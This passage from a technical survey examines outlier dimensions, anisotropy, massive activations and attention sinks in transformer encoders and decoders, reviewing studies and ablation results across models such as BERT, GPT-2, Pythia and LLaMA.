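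Studies with more models have mostly measured how concentration changes with depth, not how many dimensions cause it. In *The Shape of Learning*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2023) compared three encoders (BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT) with a much larger group of decoders, including GPT-2, GPT-J, Falcon-7B, Llama 2 and versions of OPT from 125 million to 13 billion parameters. They ran cleaned Wikipedia text through each model, collected embeddings in batches of at least 4,096, and computed the share of centred variance along the top principal component.

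The decoders' profiles were bell-shaped, with the highest concentration in the middle layers, while the encoders' were flatter. Razzhigaev and colleagues plot the profiles but do not tabulate them, so the size of the difference is hard to state. Still, in the middle layers a single direction accounts for more of the variance in decoders than in encoders, which is hard to reconcile with reading the 2021 claim to mean that encoders are the more concentrated family.

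A few tokens could produce the bell-shaped curve. By Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues' bound, one embedding 100 times as long as the rest would account for at least 71% of the summed squared lengths in a batch of 4,096. Massive activations in LLaMA2-7B appear early and disappear near the end, which matches the curve's rise and fall. In GPT-2, the middle-layer concentration nearly vanished when Delisle and Tan left out the first position. Razzhigaev and colleagues do not report results without first tokens, so the difference they found between encoders and decoders may come from more extreme first tokens in decoders rather than from ordinary tokens crowding along one line.

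They also followed several decoders through training. In Bloom-3B and Pythia-2.8B, the concentration grew and then levelled off. They also estimated intrinsic dimension, the number of directions the embeddings fill locally, from the distances r₁ and r₂ between each embedding and its two nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, the probability that r₂ is more than μ times r₁ is μ⁻ᵈ. The second neighbour is therefore more than twice as far away as the first a quarter of the time in two dimensions, but only about once in a thousand times in ten dimensions. Averaged over layers, the estimate climbed sharply early in training and later declined in the models they tracked. All of those models were decoders, so this rise and fall can't be counted as a difference from encoders.

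In April 2026, Bernas and colleagues studied training in both encoders and decoders. They used three encoders (two sizes of the multilingual EuroBERT and the French ModernCamemBERT) and seven decoders (three from the Pythia suite, two SmolLM2 models, OLMo-1B and Gaperon-1.5B). They argue that frequent words settle into a small region of the embedding space early in training, and that further training keeps strengthening the directions those words already occupy.

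Bernas and colleagues' measurements of stored token vectors, before any context enters, show the difference between encoders and decoders most directly. For each token, they computed how far its vector moved from its average position over the later checkpoints, then correlated that distance with the logarithm of the token's frequency. The correlation was about −0.5 in the Pythia and SmolLM2 decoders, so frequent tokens tended to move less. It was −0.2 in the smaller EuroBERT encoder and about +0.1 in the larger. Bernas and colleagues treat EuroBERT as a weaker case of the same effect, partly because the smallest and largest distances still shifted slightly in the expected direction. That description fits the larger model poorly, because its correlation has the opposite sign.

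They suggest two reasons for the difference, neither of which is attention direction. EuroBERT's training masked half of the tokens, compared with 15% for BERT, and its developers balanced the data across languages, which would have reduced the share of common English words. If these explanations are right, a decoder trained on similarly balanced data would also show a weak effect, and an encoder like BERT might show a strong one.

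Their main experiment looked at gradients, which determine how training changes the weights. For each of 24 tokens per model, they found up to 12 directions along which activations varied most during the first 30% of training. They then divided the average gradient energy per direction by the average for an equal number of directions at right angles to these. A ratio above 1 means that training is concentrating on directions the model already uses.

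According to the paper, encoders, "especially EuroBERT", show weaker alignment than decoders, but this weakness is largely specific to EuroBERT. In the middle layer, the ratio for the larger EuroBERT fell from 21 early in training to 2.3 late in training. Over the same period, it fell from 59 to 22 for the decoder OLMo-1B and rose from 66 to 337 for the encoder ModernCamemBERT.

A supplementary analysis of one encoder and two decoders does show a sharp difference by depth. Bernas and colleagues decomposed the activations of each model's feed-forward networks into 600 directions and computed their effective rank. These are the values for the final group of checkpoints:

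| Model | Type | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroBERT-210M | Encoder | 197 | 7.2 | 119 |
| Pythia-410M | Decoder | 128 | 204 | 2.2 |
| SmolLM2-360M | Decoder | 88 | 214 | 1.9 |

The encoder's embeddings contract in the middle layers and then expand again, while the decoders' embeddings contract in the final layers. EuroBERT's middle layer had an effective rank of 164 in the earliest checkpoints, so the contraction developed during training. In each model's most contracted layer, a single principal component accounts for at least 70% of the variance.

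This seems to contradict Razzhigaev and colleagues, who found decoders most concentrated in the middle layers. But they measured embeddings, while this result comes from feed-forward outputs. An extreme value stays in the embeddings of every layer until a later layer cancels it, but it appears in the feed-forward outputs only at the layers that write and cancel it. If a decoder cancels its massive activations just before predicting the next token, its embeddings would be highly concentrated in the middle layers and its feed-forward outputs near the end. That would reconcile the two findings, but no one has checked it in these models. Also, one encoder is weak evidence about where encoders in general contract.

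### Counting high-variance dimensions

The most balanced comparison so far is by Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*. They fine-tuned (further trained) four encoders and four decoders on each of five tasks, with four random seeds per task. Each task had two possible answers, such as whether a film review is positive or whether two questions mean the same thing. They called a dimension an outlier if its variance across sentence embeddings was at least five times the average. This threshold is low, since in a 768-dimensional model it amounts to 0.65% of the total variance.

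The table also shows how much accuracy fell, on average, when a simple threshold on one dimension replaced the full classifier.

| Model | Type | Outliers before fine-tuning | Outliers after | Accuracy loss, most variable dimension | Accuracy loss, best dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Encoder | 2 | 62 | 16.3% | 1.5% |
| ALBERT | Encoder | 3 | 60 | 6.1% | 1.9% |
| DistilBERT | Encoder | 3 | 25 | 19.1% | 4.4% |
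| RoBERTa | Encoder | 4 | 64 | 19.2% | 0.4% |
| GPT-2 | Decoder | 6 | 8 | 2.9% | 2.5% |
| Pythia-70M | Decoder | 2 | 4 | 12.6% | 10.3% |
| Pythia-160M | Decoder | 35 | 27 | 7.5% | 5.2% |
| Pythia-410M | Decoder | 11 | 129 | 11.4% | 3.9% |

Before fine-tuning, the decoders tend to have more outliers than the encoders, as the claim predicts, with two to 35 in the decoders and two to four in the encoders. But the counts vary far more among the decoders than between the two families. The three Pythia models have 2, 35 and 11 outliers even though they share a design and a training dataset, so neither attention direction nor the data can explain the spread.

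The pattern reverses after fine-tuning. Rudman and colleagues write that far more outlier dimensions emerge in the encoders than in the decoders. This is true for three of the decoders but not for Pythia-410M, which has 129, the most of any model. The counts after fine-tuning include every dimension that passed the threshold in any of 20 training runs, so BERT's 62 may not all have been outliers in the same run. GPT-2's outliers are much more stable. Its three largest were the same before and after fine-tuning, and some of its dimensions passed the threshold in every run, as did some of RoBERTa's.

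GPT-2's outliers are also unusually large. The variance of its largest one averaged 619 before fine-tuning and 3,512 after, compared with 0.10 and 4.9 for BERT. Raw variances depend on the overall scale of a model's embeddings, so they exaggerate the contrast, but GPT-2's outliers also account for a larger share of the total variance.

Whether encoders or decoders lost more classification accuracy depended on which single dimension was used. With only the most variable dimension, the encoders lost 15% of their accuracy on average and the decoders 9%. On one task, deciding whether a sentence answers a question, GPT-2 fell only from 87.8% to 85.9%, while RoBERTa fell from 92.8% to 59.7%. But ALBERT, an encoder, lost less than any decoder except GPT-2. When Rudman and colleagues tried every dimension and kept the best, the encoders lost 2% on average and the decoders 5%. On the same question-answering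 task, BERT's fifth most variable dimension did almost as well as the full model.

The best-dimension figures are somewhat inflated, because the best of several hundred thresholds partly reflects luck. Small losses also mean little where the full model was hardly better than guessing, as Pythia-70M was at recognising paraphrases. Even so, the encoders clearly can hold the answer to a task in one coordinate, but it tends not to be the one with the highest variance, whereas in GPT-2 it usually is.

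Parupudi's survey includes four encoders and five decoders that had received only their original training. A single coordinate held more than 1% of the variance in all five decoders and in every encoder except multilingual BERT. In GPT-2 the share was 41%, but among the other models the practical consequences overlapped between encoders and decoders. Replacing cosine with the best alternative measure improved agreement with human labels by 0.057 for the encoder RoBERTa, 0.060 for the encoder ELECTRA and 0.067 for the decoder Qwen2.5-7B.

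Further training can move a model across the 1% line without any change to its attention. Parupudi tested two search models built on the decoder Mistral-7B and trained to give related texts high cosine similarities. E5-Mistral stayed above the line, but SFR-Embedding-Mistral fell below it.

### Models matched on training data

None of these comparisons holds the training data fixed. In the studies by Rudman and colleagues, Razzhigaev, Bernas and Parupudi, the encoders and decoders come from different laboratories and were trained on different text collections. The Ettin suite would allow a much cleaner test because its encoders and decoders are matched in size and trained on the same data. No one appears to have published cosine contributions, variance shares or outlier counts for these models.

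Even in matched pairs, each encoder differs from its decoder partner in both attention pattern and training task. A consistent difference between encoders and decoders would therefore show that model family matters, but not whether the attention pattern or the training task is responsible.

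## How dominant dimensions form and what happens when they are removed

Besides attention pattern and training task, researchers have suggested that dominant dimensions could come from learned normalisation weights, position vectors, word frequency, self-attention in general or the training algorithm. Some of these could make embeddings point the same way without favouring any one dimension, while others could concentrate the shared direction in a single dimension. Both kinds of cause are probably needed to explain why BERT's dominant direction lies along one dimension and GPT-2's mostly does not.

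### Normalisation weights and position vectors

In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) examined the scale γ and bias β at the end of each encoder layer. They called a dimension an outlier if both values were at least three standard deviations from the layer's mean in at least half of the layers, with looser thresholds for some models. BERT-base had two outliers, dimensions 308 and 381. Because γ and β are the same for every token, they can make a dimension extreme throughout a text. Up to 95% of tokens had abnormally large values in the outlier dimensions. Removing the outliers made the embeddings much more evenly spread.

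They also trained a smaller BERT from scratch. After about 50,000 steps, γ and β in one dimension began to diverge from their values in the other dimensions, and the model's loss began to fall around the same time. Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* that both events coincided with the end of warm-up, the opening phase in which the training step size increases, so the timing is weak evidence that one caused the other.

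In *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020) traced the extreme values to the position vectors that BERT adds to its input. In their copy of BERT, 96.6% of embeddings had their lowest value in dimension 557. Among the position vectors, only the first was extreme in that dimension. In RoBERTa, every embedding and 99.8% of position vectors from the fourth onward had their highest value in dimension 588.

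To test the link, Luo and colleagues trained RoBERTa from scratch with and without position vectors. Only the model with position vectors developed outliers. But an encoder without them can't use word order, and this one predicted much worse, with a perplexity (e raised to the loss) of 354, compared with 4.3 for the normal model. It may lack outliers simply because it learned so little. Position vectors also aren't required in general, because Llama models add none to the running vector and still have massive activations.

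### Word frequency

Puccetti and colleagues proposed that outliers arise because some tokens are far more common than others. In BERT, the size of a token's value in dimensions 308 and 381 correlated with the token's frequency in the training text, much more strongly than in random dimensions. The correlation was strongest in the middle layers for dimension 381 and in the early layers for dimension 308.

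They tested this by training three medium-sized BERT models from the same starting weights on differently prepared text. The table shows each model's accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another.

| Training text | Full model | Without the most damaging outlier | Without the other outlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| End marker after every sentence | 79.6% | 66.9% | 78.8% |
| End marker only after each 256-token chunk | 79.2% | 47.4% | no clear second outlier |
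| End marker after every sentence, many common tokens replaced by rare ones | 76.8% | 74.4% | 75.8% |

The third model supports the frequency explanation. It still developed two dimensions with extreme weights but depended on them much less. Its training text was also partly scrambled, which made it a worse model overall, and Puccetti and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain some of the difference.

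The second model was trained on about a tenth as many end markers, which are among the most frequent tokens, yet removing its outlier did more damage. Puccetti and colleagues suggest that a model with only one outlier relies on it more. This may be true, but then the experiment doesn't show a simple relationship between the number of frequent tokens in training and the damage caused by removing outliers.

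### Self-attention

Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, found high mean cosine similarity in at least one layer of every character-based or byte-based model they tested. These models have very small vocabularies, so they should largely escape anisotropy if rare tokens were its main cause. Speech transformers had a mean cosine of at least 0.2 in every layer. Most image networks that use convolutions instead of attention were close to isotropic. Two image transformers were too, so "inherent" in the paper's title is too strong.

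They then gave an untrained transformer block sequences of random token vectors, adding the same vector to every token and varying that vector's length. The output embeddings were always slightly more similar to one another than the inputs. As the shared vector grew longer, attention also concentrated on fewer tokens.

Attention compares a query vector from one token with a key vector from another by taking their dot product. If all queries share a component and all keys share one along the same line, some of these dot products become large. Godey and colleagues followed one BERT model through training and found that, as attention sharpened, its average query and average key came to point in the same or opposite directions. Training for sharp attention could therefore produce anisotropy as a by-product, though the two trends might have a common cause.

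This account explains why embeddings share a direction but not why one coordinate dominates, and the two can occur separately. Puccetti and colleagues found that removing two outlier dimensions from an image transformer cut its accuracy on a 100-category task from 92.5% to 84.9%, but they found no damaging outliers in the speech model wav2vec. Godey and colleagues found that mean cosine similarity, which indicates a shared direction, was low in their Vision Transformer and substantial in wav2vec.

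### The optimiser and the choice of coordinate

In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) asked why large values line up with stored dimensions. They studied a 200-million-parameter decoder using kurtosis, which is 3 for a bell curve and higher for distributions with more extreme values. If a model has no preferred axes, the coordinates of an embedding should look like draws from a bell curve. The kurtosis was far above 3, but randomly rotating the embeddings reduced it to almost exactly 3.

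They tested the possible causes in turn:

- They replaced the separate γ for each dimension with one number per layer and stopped subtracting the mean. The outliers remained.
- They rotated the trained model's weights to see whether it relied on particular axes to avoid rounding errors. Its loss barely changed.
- They trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the running vector and the layers. It performed as well as the original. Kurtosis in the running vector was about 3, but the extreme values reappeared in the axes in which the layers did their calculations.

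These results left Adam, the algorithm that trained the model, as the most likely remaining cause. Adam divides each weight's update by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients, which measure how the loss changes with the weight. Suppose two weights have gradients of 10 and 1. Plain gradient descent moves the first weight ten times as far as the second, but Adam's first step moves both equally. If the axes were rotated so that the whole gradient lay along one of them, Adam would follow the gradient exactly. Its path therefore depends on the axes. A follow-up post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, explains that rotating the weights, training, and rotating back leaves the result of plain gradient descent unchanged, but not the result of Adam.

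Elhage and colleagues called their conclusion provisional. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) later trained a decoder with 1.4 billion parameters on a trillion tokens without producing extreme outliers. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), their method, Outlier-Safe Pre-Training, replaces Adam with Muon, an optimiser that doesn't favour particular axes. It also uses a single normalisation scale per layer and adds a learned matrix after the token vectors to spread large values across dimensions. In shorter runs, Muon alone wasn't enough to prevent extreme outliers.

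Outliers persisted when only the separate scales were removed or only Adam was replaced, so either Adam or the separate scales alone seems able to sustain them. The absence of outliers also doesn't rule out a dominant direction, since one spread thinly over many dimensions would produce no extreme values.

Normalisation also divides the whole vector by one number, and this may matter more than the learned scales. 藤原 and 新納 (2026), in *突出次元の特性および発生要因に関する考察* (a Japanese study of the causes of outlier dimensions), trained GPT-2 with each normalisation step replaced by Dynamic Tanh:

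DyT(x) = γ · tanh(αx) + β

This modification keeps a learned scale and bias for each dimension but treats every coordinate separately. An ordinary GPT-2 began developing outliers at about step 3,000, whereas the modified one had none at a similar training loss.

They suggest that a large coordinate makes normalisation behave more like a fixed rescaling. If one of d coordinates equals a large constant c, the divisor is about c/√d for every token. The other coordinates then shrink by nearly the same factor in every token, which preserves differences between tokens in the overall size of those coordinates. The experiment was small, with a batch size of four. Dynamic Tanh also flattens large values, so the experiment changed two things at once.

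None of these experiments settles what γ and β do in BERT, where they change the running vector itself.

### From one feed-forward block to an attention sink

Massive activations, the extreme values that occur at only a few tokens, are better understood. Sun and colleagues noticed that they appear abruptly, within a single layer. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, found such a layer in models from several families and examined it closely in Qwen3-4B. Before layer 7, the normalised vectors of the first token and later tokens are similar in size. At layer 7, more of the first token's vector lies in dimensions where normalisation has large learned scales, so its normalised output is larger. The feed-forward network then amplifies this output, making its values hundreds of times larger than in the previous layer.

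Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, traced the trigger for massive activations to a single input value. They fed LLaMA-3.2-1B sequences of five random tokens. In one example, the first token's input to the second layer's feed-forward network had a value of 8.8 in dimension 894, and its other values were all below 2 in magnitude. The later tokens had values between about −0.8 and 1.0 in dimension 894. Only the first token developed massive activations, which can reach about 400 in this model.

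The arithmetic of the network explains the jump. For an input h, it computes

FFN(h) = W_down (SiLU(W_gate h) ⊙ W_up h)

W_gate and W_up each turn the input into a list of 8,192 numbers, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. W_down converts the result back to the model's 2,048 dimensions. SiLU(z) is close to z for large positive z and close to 0 for large negative z.

Suppose the input has a large positive value x in one dimension. Entry j is then about gⱼx in the first list and uⱼx in the second, where gⱼ and uⱼ are the weights that connect that dimension to the entry. The product of the two entries is almost zero if gⱼ is negative. If gⱼ is positive, the product is about gⱼuⱼx², so doubling x roughly quadruples the output.

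For dimension 894, one of the 8,192 entries accounts for 99.98% of the combined squared strength. The output is therefore almost exactly a multiple of one column of W_down, and that column has a few very large values. Mao and colleagues fed the network random vectors with the largest value moved to dimension 894. This produced massive activations, but moving the largest value to dimension 0 or 1742 did not. They found a controlling dimension in all six decoders they tested, which had between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. In some, the trigger was a large negative value.

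It remains unclear how the first token gets its value of 8.8. A particular word can't be responsible, because the tokens were random and the sequences had no start marker. Nor can a position vector, because LLaMA doesn't add one. But under causal attention the first token can attend only to itself, while every later token can receive a mixture of information from itself and earlier tokens. An early layer could use that difference to mark the first position. This is an inference from the architecture, and it doesn't explain why some models also develop massive activations at full stops.

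After the feed-forward network writes the extreme values, the running vector carries them forward, and each later layer receives a normalised copy. In LLaMA2-7B, which has 4,096 dimensions, the two most extreme values average 2,557 and −1,507, so normalisation divides every value by about 46. Before the learned scales apply, the extreme values become 55 and −32, while an ordinary value of 0.2 shrinks to 0.004. Later layers therefore receive nearly the same vector at this position regardless of the text.

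A nearly constant vector produces a nearly constant key. Sun and colleagues found that attention scores for tokens with massive activations were slightly positive, while many other scores were negative. Attention weights are proportional to e raised to the score, so a small difference in scores can produce a large difference in weights. If one token has a score of 1 and twenty others have −3, the first receives 73% of the attention. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Shi and colleagues found that sinks begin in the layer right after the massive activation appears.

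An attention sink may be useful because attention weights always add up to 1. Even when nothing in the text is relevant to an attention head, its weight must go to some token, and a sink token adds roughly the same vector to the head's output each time. Sun and colleagues therefore described massive activations as a substitute for a bias term. When they gave GPT-2 an extra learned key and value that didn't belong to any token, it trained without developing massive activations.

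Attention sinks and massive activations can still occur separately. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) reports that one change to the attention formula removes the sink but leaves the massive activation. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* reports that weakening gradients on the value path removes the massive activation but leaves the sink.

### How massive activations develop during training

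*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* builds on a gradient-based explanation of why the values become so large. The forward pass doesn't explain it, since normalisation removes most of the effect of a vector's length. Under causal attention, many later tokens attend to the sink, so it accumulates gradients from all of them. Normalisation divides the gradient by the size of the vector, so a larger vector reduces the total gradient. In a 51-million-parameter model, removing large coordinates one at a time changed the gradient roughly as this rule predicts. Removing the largest reduced the vector's overall size by only about 5%, so it was one of several contributors to that size.

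Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, limits the growth. When the researchers switched it off near the peak, the typical size of the values kept rising. With weight decay on, it fell by 11% at a constant step size and by 18% when the step size also declined. The peak size of the massive activation was roughly proportional to one over the square root of the decay strength, so quadrupling the decay would halve the peak.

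Adam also helped maintain the large coordinates in Pythia-410M. The raw gradients that maintain them were about a hundred times too weak to offset weight decay, but Adam enlarges small, persistent gradients, which made them strong enough.

Which dimensions develop extreme values is largely a matter of chance. Three Pythia-410M models that differed only in their random seed had no overlap among their three largest sink dimensions. The number of sink dimensions also varied between seeds, from one to three. Within a run, the final top three were established after about 4,000 of 143,000 training steps.

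Limited evidence suggests similar variation in encoders. The published BERT-medium had two outliers, while the one that Kovaleva and colleagues trained on a smaller collection of text had one. This weakens any comparison based on a single trained BERT and a single trained GPT-2, because some of the difference between "one dimension" and "several" could come from the random seed.

### What carries over to encoders

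Only some steps in this sequence depend on causal attention, which makes the first token special because it can attend only to itself and every later token can attend to it. The feed-forward network and normalisation process each token separately, so they work the same way in an encoder. Gradients can also accumulate at any token that receives a lot of attention.

Massive activations don't require causal attention. Sun and colleagues found them in many image transformers, where patches (the image equivalent of tokens) can attend in every direction. The activations were again in fixed dimensions and acted as constants, but they appeared at different patches in different images. Causal attention therefore seems to influence where a massive activation appears more than whether one appears.

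The nearest equivalent in BERT is its heavy attention to punctuation and to the special tokens at the start and end of the input. Puccetti and colleagues found that tokens with large values in dimensions 308 and 381 tended to receive more attention from the rest of the text. When the researchers zeroed both dimensions throughout the model, the attention to these tokens disappeared in an example from layer 10.

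But BERT can't carry an extreme value forward as a pre-norm decoder does, because it normalises the running vector twice in every layer. None of 768 numbers with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 can exceed about 28, so anything larger must come from γ or β. XLNet is also a post-norm model, so the average of 180 in its largest dimension requires a γ of at least 6.5, a large β, or some of both. This fits the idea that normalisation placement explains why each post-norm model's dominant direction is so close to one stored dimension. The studies that traced massive activations to a single feed-forward block all used decoders, so it is unknown whether text encoders have a comparable block.

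### A large value at one token or at every token

A massive activation at the first token affects few comparisons between randomly chosen tokens, while a dimension that is large at every token affects all of them. GPT-2 seems to have both, since its token embeddings are still similar to each other when first tokens are left out.

Massive activations and dimensions that are large across tokens also respond to different changes in training, so a remedy for one won't necessarily fix the other. 藤原 and 新納 included the extra key and value that prevent massive activations in their GPT-2, and it still developed dimensions that were large across tokens.

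Vemula's experiment shows how easily outlier dimensions and massive activations can be confused. It tested whether massive activations arise because one running vector has to serve both as working memory and as the basis for the final prediction. Decoders with a separate vector for the prediction also developed an outlier in that vector, which Vemula took as evidence that massive activations have a function. But in the ordinary 290-million-parameter model used for comparison, the largest dimension was only 1.01 times as large at the first token as on average, so it was an outlier dimension at all tokens rather than a massive activation in Sun and colleagues' sense. In the separate vector, the ratio was 3.4. The experiment is better evidence that outliers of some kind are hard to remove than that massive activations are necessary.

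### What happens when dominant dimensions are removed

Removal tests seem to disagree about whether dominant dimensions matter. In the table, a higher loss means worse prediction.

| Study | Model | What the researchers set to zero | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kovaleva and colleagues | BERT-base | Two outlier dimensions | All 12 layers | Loss rose from 2.30 to 4.53 |
| | BERT-base | The same two | Last two layers | Loss rose to 2.67 |
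| | BERT-base | The same two | Last layer | Little change |
| | RoBERTa-base | Two outlier dimensions | All 12 layers | Loss rose from 1.99 to 7.85 |
| | XLNet-base | Two most damaging dimensions | All 12 layers | Loss rose from 5.2 to 8.4 |
| | GPT-2 large | One dimension of the feed-forward output | All layers | Loss rose from 3.0 to 3.2 |
| Timkey and van Schijndel | GPT-2, XLNet | Dimensions that dominate cosine, one at a time | Last layer | Very little change in predictions |
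| | BERT | The same | Last layer | A milder mismatch between cosine share and influence |
| Sun and colleagues | LLaMA2-7B | Four massive activations | Layer 2 | Average accuracy fell from 69% to 37% |

A loss of 2.30 means that BERT typically assigns the correct token a probability of 10%, and a loss of 4.53 means about 1%. Removing two random dimensions left the loss at 2.31.

Timkey and van Schijndel zeroed one dimension at a time in each of the last four layers and measured how much the model's predicted probabilities changed. They then compared each dimension's share of the total influence with its share of cosine similarity. In the final layer of both GPT-2 and XLNet, the dimensions that dominated cosine similarity had a negligible share of the influence. This was not true in every case, and they noted that removing a rogue dimension often changed the predictions more than removing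 an ordinary one.

The two studies are consistent, because most of their disagreement comes from the choice of layer. Removing large dimensions from XLNet-base, which appears in both studies, does serious damage throughout the model but almost none at the final layer. In BERT, Kovaleva and colleagues saw the damage grow as they removed dimensions from more layers.

A dimension in the last layer affects only the final scores. If it has the same value for every token, it adds a fixed amount to each word's score. If that amount is nearly the same for all words, it cancels out when the model converts the scores to probabilities. A value of 180 in that dimension can then dominate cosine similarity without affecting the prediction.

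A dominant value in an earlier layer affects every later layer. Suppose a middle layer of XLNet had the values measured in its last layer, with one coordinate at 180 and the others having a standard deviation of 0.77. Ignoring what the next sublayer adds, the next normalisation would divide by about 6.5 with the large coordinate and 0.77 without it. Removing that coordinate would therefore make all the others more than eight times larger after normalisation. It could also disrupt attention, which is Puccetti and colleagues' tentative explanation for the damage in BERT.

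BERT's milder mismatch may have a similar cause. BERT applies another learned transformation and another normalisation to its last-layer embedding before predicting a word, while GPT-2 and XLNet compute word scores directly from theirs. A change to the embedding therefore has more opportunity to affect BERT's predictions.

The studies also chose their dimensions differently. Kovaleva and colleagues selected dimensions with extreme scales (γ) and biases (β) in the same position across many layers, while Timkey and van Schijndel ranked them by cosine contribution. Position seems to matter as well as size. In BERT, zeroing the 24 largest biases and their matching scales, regardless of position, raised the loss to 3.42, while zeroing the same number of weights in the two outlier dimensions raised it to 4.53.

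The GPT-2 result is the hardest to compare. Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed only what the feed-forward networks wrote to the dimension, so the token vectors and attention could still contribute to it. They attributed the small effect to the model's size, but the gentler intervention could also explain it. However, removing six dimensions increased GPT-2's perplexity more than 300-fold, which is consistent with the model spreading its dominant direction over several dimensions.

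Setting a value to zero can exaggerate its importance. When Sun and colleagues zeroed four massive activations in LLaMA2-7B, accuracy fell from 68.95% to 37%, about the level of guessing, but when they replaced the activations with their average values, accuracy was 68.94%. The model therefore depended on these activations having roughly their usual values, not on how they varied between texts. We can't determine from Kovaleva and colleagues' zeroing test which of the two BERT depends on.

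A classifier trained after the outliers are removed can often perform almost as well as one trained with them. When Kovaleva and colleagues disabled BERT's two outliers after fine-tuning, scores fell by as much as 44 points, but disabling them before fine-tuning lowered no task's score by more than 3. Luo and colleagues deleted outliers from finished embeddings, which doesn't affect the network's own calculations, and found no loss on three supervised tasks.

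## Whether newer generative models show the same pattern

The only published cosine contributions for transformers appear to be for BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. There seem to be none for any Llama, Mistral, Pythia, OLMo, Gemma or Qwen model, or for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. Wang and colleagues removed principal components from Qwen2.5, but that doesn't show how many stored dimensions account for its cosine similarity. The evidence about newer decoders is therefore indirect. It bears on three separate questions: whether these models have dominant dimensions, how many dimensions dominate, and whether cosine similarity still suffers.

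### Outlier dimensions in eight decoders

All eight decoders that Macocco and colleagues examined, which have 7 to 14 billion parameters, have outlier dimensions in the last layer. To find out what these dimensions do, the researchers gave each model 100-word passages from Wikipedia and checked whether its top prediction for the next token was correct. They repeated the test with the outlier dimensions set to zero, and again with all the other dimensions set to zero.

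| Model | Outliers | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy without outliers | Accuracy with outliers only | Distinct tokens predicted, full model | Distinct tokens predicted without outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 4.7% | 7,504 | 11,116 |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% | 1.7% | 6,334 | 7,098 |
| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 1.2% | 8,034 | 12,030 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 7.4% | 8,317 | 13,320 |
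| Qwen2.5-14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 1.3% | 8,171 | 11,233 |
| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 0.0% | 7,911 | 9,026 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 0.1% | 8,229 | 8,539 |
| StableLM-2-12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 0.0% | 8,029 | 1,821 |

Zeroing the outlier dimensions lowered accuracy by 5 to 19 points in six of the models but hardly affected OPT and Gemma. Zeroing the same number of random dimensions never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 points.

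The published averages also give a rough idea of how the outliers share their dominance. In OPT, the magnitudes of the four outliers are on average 29.1 standard deviations above the mean magnitude of all last-layer values, with a spread of 11. For Qwen's 38, the average is 8.8 and the spread 7.1. A group's share of the total squared spread in magnitude is its fraction of the dimensions times its mean squared score:

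- OPT: 4/5,120 × (29.1² + 11²) = 0.76
- Qwen: 38/5,120 × (8.8² + 7.1²) = 0.95

If the published spreads are standard deviations across outliers, each outlier accounts on average for about 19% in OPT and 2.5% in Qwen. A few of Qwen's outliers must be much larger than the others, because its spread is nearly as big as its average. These shares measure size and ignore sign, so they can't replace cosine contributions.

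### How outliers favour common words

A decoder scores each word w in its vocabulary by multiplying the last-layer embedding h by that word's row of the output matrix U. The score splits into two sums:

score(w) = Σ (outliers) hᵢUᵢ(w) + Σ (other dimensions) hᵢUᵢ(w)

If the outlier values hardly change between contexts, the first sum is close to a fixed number for each word. This sum affects predictions only if it differs between words, and in five of the eight models it is larger for common words. With only its outliers active, OLMo predicted "the" for 21,532 of the 50,000 passages and got 7.4% of the answers right. That accuracy is not very surprising, since the correct answer is "the" or "a" 7.5% of the time.

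Macocco and colleagues found that such a model can still predict rarer words because its other dimensions outweigh the outliers. The outliers keep favouring "the" even where it doesn't fit, rather than changing to count against it. In contexts where Pythia-12B predicted "States", the outliers still added about 5 to the score for "the" and only a little to the score for "States". A lead of 5 would make a word about 148 times as likely (e⁵), so the remaining 5,084 dimensions have to favour "States" by a larger margin.

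The outliers therefore work much like a bias term that encodes word frequency. If so, replacing them with their average values should do much less damage than setting them to zero. Sun and colleagues found this for massive activations, but the published tests of these outliers only set them to zero.

In OPT and Gemma, the outliers' contributions to the score sum to roughly zero, even for the words that these models predict from the outliers alone. These are the only two of the eight models that use the same matrix to look up input tokens and to score output words. GPT-2 also shares its matrix, and its last-layer rogue dimensions had a negligible share of the influence on predictions. Sharing the matrix may make it harder to reserve coordinates for word frequency, though two models out of eight are weak evidence for this. StableLM is an exception in a different way. It predicts far fewer distinct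 tokens without its outliers, so they must do something other than promote common words.

When Puccetti and colleagues removed the outliers from BERT, they saw the opposite effect, and the model predicted more common words. Macocco and colleagues point to differences in the type of model and the definition of an outlier. The layer could matter too. Removing dimensions throughout BERT disrupts how it processes context, which may lead it to predict common words instead, whereas removing them from a decoder's last layer changes only the word scores.

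Checkpoints of Pythia-12B suggest that the model learned to favour common words before it relied on outlier dimensions to do so. At step 500, it had one outlier and already overpredicted words such as "the" and "and". By step 4,000 it had 38 outliers, but removing them lowered accuracy only from 31.1% to 30.7%. At step 64,000 it had 21, and removing them lowered accuracy from 41.1% to 35.7%. Only 11 of the 38 outliers at step 4,000 were still outliers at the end of training.

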